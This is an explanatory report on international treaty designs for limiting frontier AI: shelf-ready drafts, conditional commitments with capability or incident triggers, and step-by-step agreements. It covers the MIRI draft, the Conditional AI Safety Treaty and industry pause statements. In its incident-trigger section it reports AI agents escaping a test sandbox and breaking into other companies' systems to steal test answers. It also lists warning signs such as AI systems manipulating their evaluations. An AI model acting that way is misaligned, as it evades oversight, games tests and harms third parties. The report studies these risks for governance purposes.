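# Shelf-ready drafts, conditional commitments and step-by-step agreements in AI treaty-making

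## What the three approaches are and how a treaty takes effect

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that qualifies this year may not next year. An international agreement to limit frontier AI systems would commit governments to restrict building them. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

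Governments do not look close to accepting an AI treaty. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) observed that this stance contrasts even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Fear of catastrophic risk had nonetheless put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), and they agreed to open a dialogue. At home, the Trump administration works through a nonbinding accord with the leading AI companies. On December 3 the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

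Suppose a government thinks the world may need limits on frontier AI but will not accept them today, because the costs to its own companies would be certain and immediate while the danger is still in dispute. Its officials also suspect that a shock, such as a serious accident or a sudden jump in AI capabilities, might change minds within days. They can prepare for that moment in three ways.

A shelf-ready draft is a complete treaty text, prepared in advance, that no state has signed. One example is the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would cap the computation used to train AI.

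A conditional commitment is an obligation that a state accepts now but that applies only once a stated condition is met. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed one such agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The trigger is the event or measurement that makes the obligation apply. A capability trigger is based on what an AI system can do, or on a proxy such as the computation used to train it. An incident trigger is an event such as an AI system causing serious harm or escaping its developer's control.

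A step-by-step agreement is a limited agreement that applies at once and that its parties mean to follow with stronger ones.

### Training compute and verification

Any limit has to specify which AI systems it covers. Most proposals do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so a threshold can serve as a first filter for systems that might be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

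A fixed compute threshold is a rough filter because it goes out of date as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under the cap.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Compute helps here too, because AI chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors could compare chip sales with customs data, require cloud companies to report heavy users, look for data centres in satellite and infrared images, and visit the sites. Devices inside the chips might one day do some of this monitoring, but Scholefield and colleagues rank them as the least feasible option, and customs and financial intelligence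 as the most. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, take the broader view that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified and independently audited.

### From draft to binding law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the basic rules on how states make treaties, and the UN's *Treaty Handbook* (2012) describes how they do so in practice. A treaty passes through five stages, or six if it contains a conditional commitment.

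Anyone, including a ministry, a university or a campaign group, can draft a complete treaty, but the draft has no legal force. Negotiation starts when states bargain over a text. It ends with adoption, which requires the consent of all the states that took part or, at an international conference, a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The negotiators also fix one version as authentic to prevent later disputes over the wording.

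States next sign the treaty, but in most treaties among many states, signing does not yet commit them to carry it out. Each state signs subject to ratification and becomes bound only after it has deposited a formal instrument declaring its consent. This gives the government time, generally with no deadline, to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. Some treaties let states consent through signature alone, known in the United Nations handbook as "definitive signature". This is common in treaties between two states but rare in treaties among many. The United States and China could in principle use it for a treaty between them, though each government would first have to meet its own constitutional requirements.

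A treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it only at its entry into force. If the text gives no rule for this, every negotiating state must consent first. Most texts do give one, usually a participation condition, under which the treaty binds only when enough states, or named states, have joined. The refugee protocol of 1967 needed six states, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The tropical timber agreement of 2006 also counted market share. Its ordinary entry into force required twelve producer governments and ten consumer governments with 60 per cent of world imports. An AI treaty could similarly count shares of the world's AI chips. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until every state listed in its annex has ratified it, so any one of them can block it by refusing.

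Activation is the extra stage. It is the moment when a dormant obligation in a treaty already in force begins to apply.

A treaty could do without activation and put the trigger in its entry-into-force clause, so that the whole treaty took effect only after, say, a grave AI accident. That treaty would be weaker, because before entry into force a state that has ratified has very few obligations to the others, and under the Vienna Convention it has even those only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The trigger might take ten years to occur, or never occur. If the treaty is in force and only the article on limits is inactive, the articles on reporting and inspection can operate from the first day, and the parties will have had practice with them when the trigger occurs.

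When a shock comes, governments would be at different points in this sequence under each of the three approaches. Those with a shelf-ready draft have finished only the drafting. They must still negotiate whatever they dislike in it, sign it, ratify it and bring it into force. Those with a conditional commitment have done all of that before the shock, and only activation remains. Those with a step-by-step agreement already have a modest treaty in operation, but they may still have to draft the stronger one they now want. A framework convention somewhat shortens the process of reaching that stronger treaty. States first accept broad obligations and a standing forum, then add detailed protocols, as they did under the UN climate convention.

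### What signature alone obliges a state to do

Signing a treaty subject to ratification has some effect even before the state ratifies. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes it as a sign that the state is willing to continue with the treaty-making process. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the signatory must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to join. The article prescribes no form or notice period for announcing that intention. After ratifying, a state has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force.

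A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty to pause large training runs does not have to pause anything, because signature creates no positive obligations. But Article 18 bars it from defeating the treaty's purpose in advance, and lawyers could argue for a long time over what that covers. Shipping a large stock of AI chips to a country outside the treaty, where no inspector could reach them, could plausibly count. Finishing a training run that is already under way probably would not, since the parties could still pause later runs. However, if the treaty was meant to keep a particular kind of system from ever existing, a single run might be enough to defeat its purpose. Article 18 gives no way to settle this beforehand.

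A shelf-ready draft places no obligations on any government before someone signs it.

### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, without waiting for ratification to bring it into force, if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, explains that provisional application is legally binding unless the states agree otherwise, and that a state in breach is responsible under international law as it would be for breaching any other obligation.

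Provisional application suits a government in a hurry because it can begin on signature, on a set date or on notification. The United Kingdom and the European Union signed their trade and cooperation agreement on December 30, 2020 and applied it provisionally from January 1, 2021. Provisional application can also be limited to selected articles, so parties to an AI treaty could start a pause immediately and set up the inspectorate after ratification. A state may be able to apply a treaty provisionally even if the treaty has no clause on the matter. Syria announced that it would do this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no party objected, although the International Law Commission's position is now that the other states should expressly accept such an offer.

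A government can leave provisional application about as easily as it joined. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, it only has to notify the others that it does not intend to become a party, and the guide sets no minimum notice. A state that agreed to a pause in the week after an accident could withdraw by letter once the alarm had faded. Domestic law also limits provisional application. The guide warns that it is not a way to get around national procedures, and some governments may be unable to use it for anything important.

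### One obligation in three forms

The differences are easiest to see in a single invented obligation: pause training runs above a set size. Let the size be 10²⁷ FLOP, purely as an illustration. A shelf-ready draft might read:

> Each party shall stop every training run above 10²⁷ FLOP on its territory and shall allow no new one. This treaty enters into force when the following states have signed it: [blank].

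As a conditional commitment, in a treaty that states have already ratified and brought into force, it becomes:

> From the activation date, each party shall stop every training run above 10²⁷ FLOP on its territory and allow no new ones. The activation date is the seventh day after the technical panel finds that an AI system has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

And the opening move of a step-by-step agreement might be:

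> Each party shall notify the others thirty days before any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP begins on its territory. Within one year the parties shall meet to negotiate a limit on such runs.

The pause is worded almost identically in the shelf-ready draft and the conditional commitment, but only the conditional commitment has parties. It also has a sentence about activation, so its parties could disagree about who sits on the panel and what counts as a copy. That sentence contains an incident trigger. Changing "has copied itself" to "is able to copy itself" would make it a capability trigger, which could apply before any harm occurred but would require someone to test for the capability. The step-by-step text contains no pause. Its parties have accepted duties to notify and to negotiate, and they may negotiate for years without agreeing on a limit.

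A government can use more than one of these approaches. It could join the notification agreement now and keep a draft treaty for the full pause ready for later.

The three approaches can be compared on several tests, including credibility, feasibility and speed. Credibility is whether a state would still honour its obligation once doing so harmed its interests. Finke assumes that, without some technical means of halting one another's AI development, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Feasibility is which governments would sign, and when. Speed is the time between the shock and a binding limit.

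A trigger resists gaming and dispute if a company or state can't satisfy its wording while defeating its intent, or deny that it has occurred. Finke studied the conditions for lifting limits and found that those easiest to verify tend to be poor measures of the actual risk, and that companies with money at stake will work to meet the letter of whatever the parties write down. If a trigger imposes limits, the same companies would have strong reason to try to stay just short of it.

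## The case for drafts kept in reserve

A shelf-ready draft has no trigger for anyone to game, because governments decide for themselves after a shock whether to use it.

Supporters of keeping drafts in reserve believe that stronger agreements are not available now. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, consider binding, enforceable coordination close to impossible today on many aspects of AI. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Middle powers such as the United Kingdom have based their growth plans on AI. A crisis could change these calculations because it leaves leaders less time, weakens vetoes and makes doing nothing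 more harmful. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) states more bluntly that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis".

A shock would also show governments what to limit. Wilkinson and colleagues describe several different crises. If a small group used AI to engineer a pathogen, governments would probably want controls on who can use models capable of this. If an autonomous weapon misidentified a target and set off a conflict, they would want rules for such weapons. If the few companies that supply most AI services failed at once and caused banks to fail too, they would want backup systems. A cap on training compute agreed years earlier would be of little use in that last case. Chatham House, the London institute that published the paper, therefore recommends modular drafts, from which governments can pick the parts that fit the crisis.

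The last argument for keeping drafts in reserve is that they save time. Leaders in a crisis should not have to negotiate from scratch. A finished text spares them months of drafting and gives every delegation the same document to amend, so delegations can argue about a figure in an article instead of whether the article should exist.

The weak point is the idea of learning from the shock, since the first clear shock might be too severe to learn from. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI have written the fullest draft so far. They want governments to adopt it now, and it is in reserve only because the political will is missing.

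### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles, with commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of the US Congress had asked them which concrete proposals would help.

Under Article I, the parties promise not to build artificial superintelligence and to stop anyone in their jurisdiction from building it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build it.

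Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The director-general of a technical body below the council can change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The training limits are in Article IV:

- Parties ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
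- They also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first see the training code and data. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using those models but not heavily modify them.

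Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The sixteen-chip threshold follows from the training limits. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, whereas 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. After installation, inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help show whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Where monitors could not tell, operators would have to switch the chips off.

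Articles VIII and IX restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Without these restrictions, Scher and colleagues argue, the compute needed to reach a given capability would keep falling about threefold a year, until monitors had to worry about home computers. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number. Even so, Scher counts verifying the research ban and finding small data centres among the plan's weak points.

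Articles X and XI add intelligence-sharing, asylum for whistleblowers, a procedure for disputes, and challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Because the Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious gap. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies and the routine monitoring of declared sites, but these help least when a site is hidden.

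States outside the treaty get much harsher treatment. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making machines. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. The parties agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression if it meets the article's conditions, but states outside the treaty have not agreed to this.

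The remaining articles cover amendment, withdrawal and the testing of permitted models. A state that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment within that time.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a shorter treaty in 2023. It has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with domestic regulation of systems above 10²¹, but far fewer institutions and procedures. States would report their own hardware, test emergency plans for halting a training run, and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. But the treaty includes the closing clauses that the MIRI draft lacks. It enters into force sixty days after the second ratification, so any two states could bring it into force, even if neither has an AI industry. The MIRI draft sets deadlines that run from entry into force but has no article on how that happens, so the Vienna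 Convention's default rule of unanimous consent would apply.

### Degrees of readiness

Both of these are advocates' drafts, the least ready kind. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, says that its drafters were not policymakers and not well versed in international law. It proposed a fifteen-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, that would decide most matters by majority, including challenge inspections. The later text replaced the council with two states, each with a veto. Advocates can easily make such a change because no government has yet agreed to anything.

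A draft with a government sponsor is further along, since the sponsor will propose and defend it in negotiations. Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of coolant gases, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A US-led draft was ready years before enough countries were willing to accept it. In the meantime, informal talks alongside the official ones let countries try out positions without being held to them.

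Kigali is good evidence that a sponsored text can survive a long wait, but weaker evidence that states will quickly adopt one after a shock. The draft amended a treaty that already had parties and institutions, and agreement formed over years. Finke points out that AI develops far faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so a draft on AI is more likely to be out of date by the time states are ready to take it up.

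The most advanced kind of unsigned text is one that negotiators have initialled to mark it as the agreed version. Initialling does not normally bind their governments, which can still refuse to sign. But the bargaining is over, so after a shock leaders would face something close to a yes-or-no decision. Getting that far is difficult because a government that rejects limits today has little reason to send negotiators to bargain over them.

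Chatham House is more hopeful about the early stages. Its researchers argue that governments can help to draft a text in calm conditions, and get credit for being prepared, without committing money or giving formal consent. But they also say that, even at the first-draft stage, states should agree on the main obligations, the language and the means of implementation, and in general terms on compliance. The MIRI draft does not meet this standard because no states have taken part.

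### What negotiators can settle in advance

Definitions are the easiest part of a treaty to draft in advance. The MIRI draft specifies how to count a FLOP, how to compare different chips with an H100 and when separate machines count as one cluster. Miotti and Wasil counted operations at 32-bit precision, while the MIRI draft converts to 16-bit or takes the raw total, whichever is higher, so two treaties with the same ceiling could treat the same training run differently. Technical experts could resolve such differences now without any government accepting a limit.

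They could do the same for inspection procedures, including who may serve as an inspector, how quickly a site must open and how to protect commercial secrets. Much of this is still to be written. Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip, the methods for monitoring chip factories and the details of monitoring training runs to future annexes, and they describe their numerical thresholds as guesses.

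When nobody can yet write a good rule, a draft could set out a process for writing one later. Finke describes a two-stage agreement for cases where states cannot say how much preparation for advanced AI would be enough. The first stage ends when they have specified this. A shelf-ready draft could similarly impose a short freeze on the largest training runs while a panel uses what the shock has revealed to work out a lasting threshold.

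Lawyers can write a council's rules of procedure in advance, but who sits on it and who has a veto are questions of power, which is why MIRI's two versions differ so much. Scher and colleagues leave the council's final membership to negotiation. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is another open problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

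Drafters cannot settle what each country will give up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement. China would have to show American inspectors the code and data behind its larger permitted training runs, which is close to the access that Wilkinson and colleagues say it cannot accept. Every other country would need permission from both powers for such runs. Whether a government accepts these terms depends on how frightened it is and what it is offered in return, and drafters cannot know either in advance.

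### The objection that an unsigned text binds nobody

Critics can therefore say that a shelf-ready draft leaves the hardest bargaining for the worst possible moment. Chatham House more or less concedes the point, since its plan defers "enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" until governments approve the text. Arms control history gives the critics some support. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991, and a shortage of draft text probably caused little of the delay.

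Supporters reply that the bargaining itself would change after a shock. A government that would never make a concession now might make it after seeing an AI system escape control, much as states became willing to accept new nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl in 1986. That willingness may not last, so saving a few months could matter. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites what followed the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Governments on several continents set up safety institutes, but within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs and the summit series had dropped "safety" from its title.

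This reply is convincing for the technical parts of a treaty. An inspection system for thousands of chip clusters would take a long time to write, and two governments that suddenly decided to stop would lose weeks or months if they had no draft ready. The reply is much less convincing on how to divide the costs. If Washington and Beijing still disagreed about that, a finished text would only bring them to the disagreement sooner. That would have some value while the alarm is fresh, but it would not by itself limit AI.

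A draft also needs people and equipment to carry it out. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. That supports preparing in advance, though it favours working organisations over unsigned documents. MIRI notes that when states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for more than a decade and could take on the inspections. AI has no equivalent agency, but governments could start preparing without a treaty. Scher and colleagues list first steps such as mapping where AI chips are, funding research on monitoring devices and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials.

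The other danger is that the draft no longer fits when the shock arrives. MIRI's draft focuses on training because its drafters did not think, in August 2025, that existing models were clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing AI research. If the shock came from an existing model, a ban on new training would leave that model running. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then also need to control how people run trained models, with more invasive monitoring. Waiting also gives states time to evade the rules. Scher warned that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre first. It would also know from a published draft how large a cluster it could keep without declaring it.

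## The case for signing conditional commitments now

A conditional commitment saves time after a shock, because governments have already negotiated and ratified it. It is also cheaper to promise than an immediate limit, because a country bears the cost of a pause only if the trigger occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cost a country $500 billion and its government thinks the trigger has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The expected cost of signing is then $25 billion. A government that considers the danger far-fetched would put the chance lower and should expect the promise to cost almost nothing. A frightened government gets its rival's signature on a limit that it thinks both will need. The two can sign the same text while disagreeing about AI, as long as both believe that the trigger will not go off by mistake.

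The idea began as the "if-then commitment", a promise made in advance that takes effect if tests find that a frontier AI system has a capability on an agreed list of red lines. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers recommended such commitments in *Science* in 2024, and Holden Karnofsky took up the idea in a paper that year. Some companies have written such promises into their safety policies.

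Otto Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed in Time in late 2024 that states make this conditional promise to one another by treaty. Many people found a global pause politically unpalatable, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had compared worrying about AI's existential risk to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. But Barten argued that one more breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. Ratification alone could easily take longer than that, so the framework had to exist beforehand.

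### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Under the central promise of Barten's first version, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide what counted as too close. Training could continue for narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, and for any general system whose developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure that Barten took from nuclear safety.

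Scholefield and colleagues, with Barten among them, turned this into a list of provisions in 2025. The word "conditional" suggests a treaty that lies dormant until something happens, but most of this one would operate from the start:

- The safety institutes set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it when necessary.
- Public evaluators test every model above the threshold while it is still in training, with access to its inner workings.
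- Auditors, who may come from accredited private firms, check each developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute they use.
- States track AI chips and accept inspections.

Only the pause is conditional. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the state must make sure that the model's development stops. A measured capability might lead the institutes to that conclusion, but no capability triggers the pause by itself.

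The pause in the 2025 provisions is much narrower than the one in Barten's article. It stops only the model that has failed its review, so a competitor's model that has passed can continue. That should make the treaty easier to accept, since it resembles the licensing of medicines or aircraft more than a moratorium. It would be less useful if the danger came from the speed of the whole field, for instance because AI systems had begun to design their successors, since institutes reviewing one model at a time might fall behind.

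The treaty is best understood as an oversight agreement that takes effect immediately and includes a conditional commitment to pause. The argument that signing imposes little burden applies only to the pause, because developers would have to pay for audits and open their models to evaluators from the start. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It makes no exception for a joint international laboratory, which several other proposals would allow to build what private companies may not. It has no rule on how a pause ends.

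### Braking before the danger arrives

A trigger tied to a dangerous capability lets every developer race until it is close to that capability, and relies on all of them to stop there. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman tries to avoid this by moving the trigger earlier. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that combats money laundering.

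Wagman does not expect Washington and Beijing to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or the military use of AI. But neither would gain from losing control of a system that could copy itself, evade oversight or help someone to cause a biological catastrophe. So she would have them negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go. They would agree in advance on early-warning indicators, which could include:

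- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that leave people less able to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing

When the indicators showed that developers were approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or stop.

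An early trigger leaves more room for error, but it rests on weaker evidence and so will produce more false alarms. Each one means a burdensome and unnecessary pause, so the parties can expect to lose more by signing. They would also have to replace words like "rapid" and "unusual" with figures that still made sense years later.

Data from the AI company Anthropic show how hard this could be. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. A treaty signed at the start of 2025 might reasonably have set a trigger at 50 per cent. That trigger would have been met within about a year, when, by Anthropic's account, people were still much better than Claude at choosing goals. The parties would have disagreed about whether this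 was a successful early warning or a false alarm.

### Capabilities, incidents and restraint by others

An incident trigger requires less science than a capability trigger, because the parties only have to establish what happened, not agree on a test. The drawback is that the commitment takes effect only after an incident has happened.

The parties also have to hear about it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a closed test system, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to steal the answers. Hugging Face contained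 the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If a treaty had relied on the developer to report the incident, the parties would have lost those days. Scholefield and colleagues want governments to require companies to report harmful incidents, partly because the public may respond to AI risks only after concrete harm.

The wording of the trigger would also have mattered. A trigger that required serious harm would probably not have applied, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A trigger that required an AI system to escape its developer's control would probably have applied. In 2024 Barten could reassure governments that all existing AI was far below the danger level and would be unaffected. A government considering a similar treaty now would have to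 ask whether the condition had already been met, because if it had, signing would mean an immediate pause. Conditional commitments are easiest to accept while the condition still looks remote, which is a good argument for signing them early.

Other promises commit a state or company to stop if its rivals stop. This addresses the fear that a rival will use the pause to get ahead. Axios compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. A promise to match the others' restraint can solve that problem if each can see what the others are doing.

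A state can join a treaty and then cheat, so a participation condition would not be enough to ensure restraint. The parties have to be able to verify each other's conduct for as long as the agreement lasts.

Taken literally, such promises can also produce a deadlock, because nobody will go first if every party will stop only after the others have. The parties need a common starting moment, which a capability or incident trigger can provide. A treaty could require all parties to stop on the seventh day after the trigger and allow any of them to resume if inspectors find that another has not stopped. The trigger would then start the pause, and restraint by others would be a condition only for continuing it.

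### What AI companies and their staff have offered

Anthropic made the best-known offer of this kind in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise, and the condition cannot be met until someone builds the means to verify it. Anthropic noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer who cheated could take the lead. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open.

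Some researchers doubted the company's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that the statement came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics could see such warnings as business strategy. OpenAI took a different line that week, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported. If anything, that is an argument for putting the condition in a treaty, where a company's motives for supporting it matter less.

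In late July, after the Hugging Face incident, employees of several leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, later put the number of signatories at over 1,300. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, arguing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

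The statement contains no if-then commitment, since it names no trigger and nobody who signed it promised to stop anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI once progress had accelerated enough, but gave no figure. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that the statement played down the chance of AI destroying civilisation. The softer language probably helped to attract the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Even so, by one count that Mowshowitz cites, only about 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, and half of the signatories worked at Anthropic.

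Amodei's essay, published in September, was more specific. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

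Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. This order makes sense because evaluators inside a company could supply some of the evidence its rivals would need before restraining themselves. Wagman objects that these evaluators would solve the problem only inside the laboratory, and that Beijing would still want to know whether an American company was continuing in secret.

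Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That is a conditional promise too, but Anthropic itself decides whether the condition has been met.

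The statements are weak evidence that companies would accept a treaty like Barten's, but better evidence that many people in the industry want governments to provide a way to check that everyone has slowed down and to hold everyone to the same rules, which companies cannot provide themselves. The United States and China have a place to begin this work. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and the Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

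### The parts of a conditional clause

The invented conditional clause given earlier stopped training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP seven days after a technical panel found that an AI system had copied itself outside its developer's control. That clause had a trigger, a decider and an obligation, but it did not say how long the pause would last or how a party could leave. Drafters could add, for example:

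> The pause lasts one year, and the parties may extend it. They may end it earlier if the panel finds that adequate safeguards are in place. A party may withdraw on four months' notice if it states the extraordinary events that require it to withdraw.

The *trigger* is the copying, but the countdown to the pause starts only when the *decider*, the technical panel, makes its finding. If the panel is slow or divided, the pause will be late. The *obligation* to stop large training runs does not fit the trigger very well because, as with the MIRI draft, a ban on new training would leave the existing system running. A better clause would also require the developer to shut that system down and help trace the copies.

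The *duration* is one year, which can be extended. For the *exit*, the parties can end the pause together or one of them can leave alone. Drafters have thought least about these last questions. Finke examined arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015, and found none that sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The agreements mostly deal with how a dissatisfied state may leave.

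Omitting a withdrawal clause is risky. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks one unless every party consents or the right to leave is implied. A government that feared being trapped in a permanent pause would have good reason not to sign.

Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. This distinction matters even more for conditional commitments than for ordinary limits. After one emergency passes, the parties may want to lift the pause but keep the treaty, so that its trigger is ready for the next one. The clause should therefore specify that the obligation becomes dormant again.

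Finke rated several possible conditions by how accurately they would reflect the real risk, how easily the parties could verify them and how much freedom they would leave to each state:

| Condition for relaxing or ending limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
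| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

A time limit is easy to check, but companies that expect it to expire can spend the pause preparing to race again. A period without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because the parties may learn little about more powerful systems from those built under the limit. Someone who wanted the limit to stay could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project, in which countries would develop frontier AI together, might need unprecedented cooperation.

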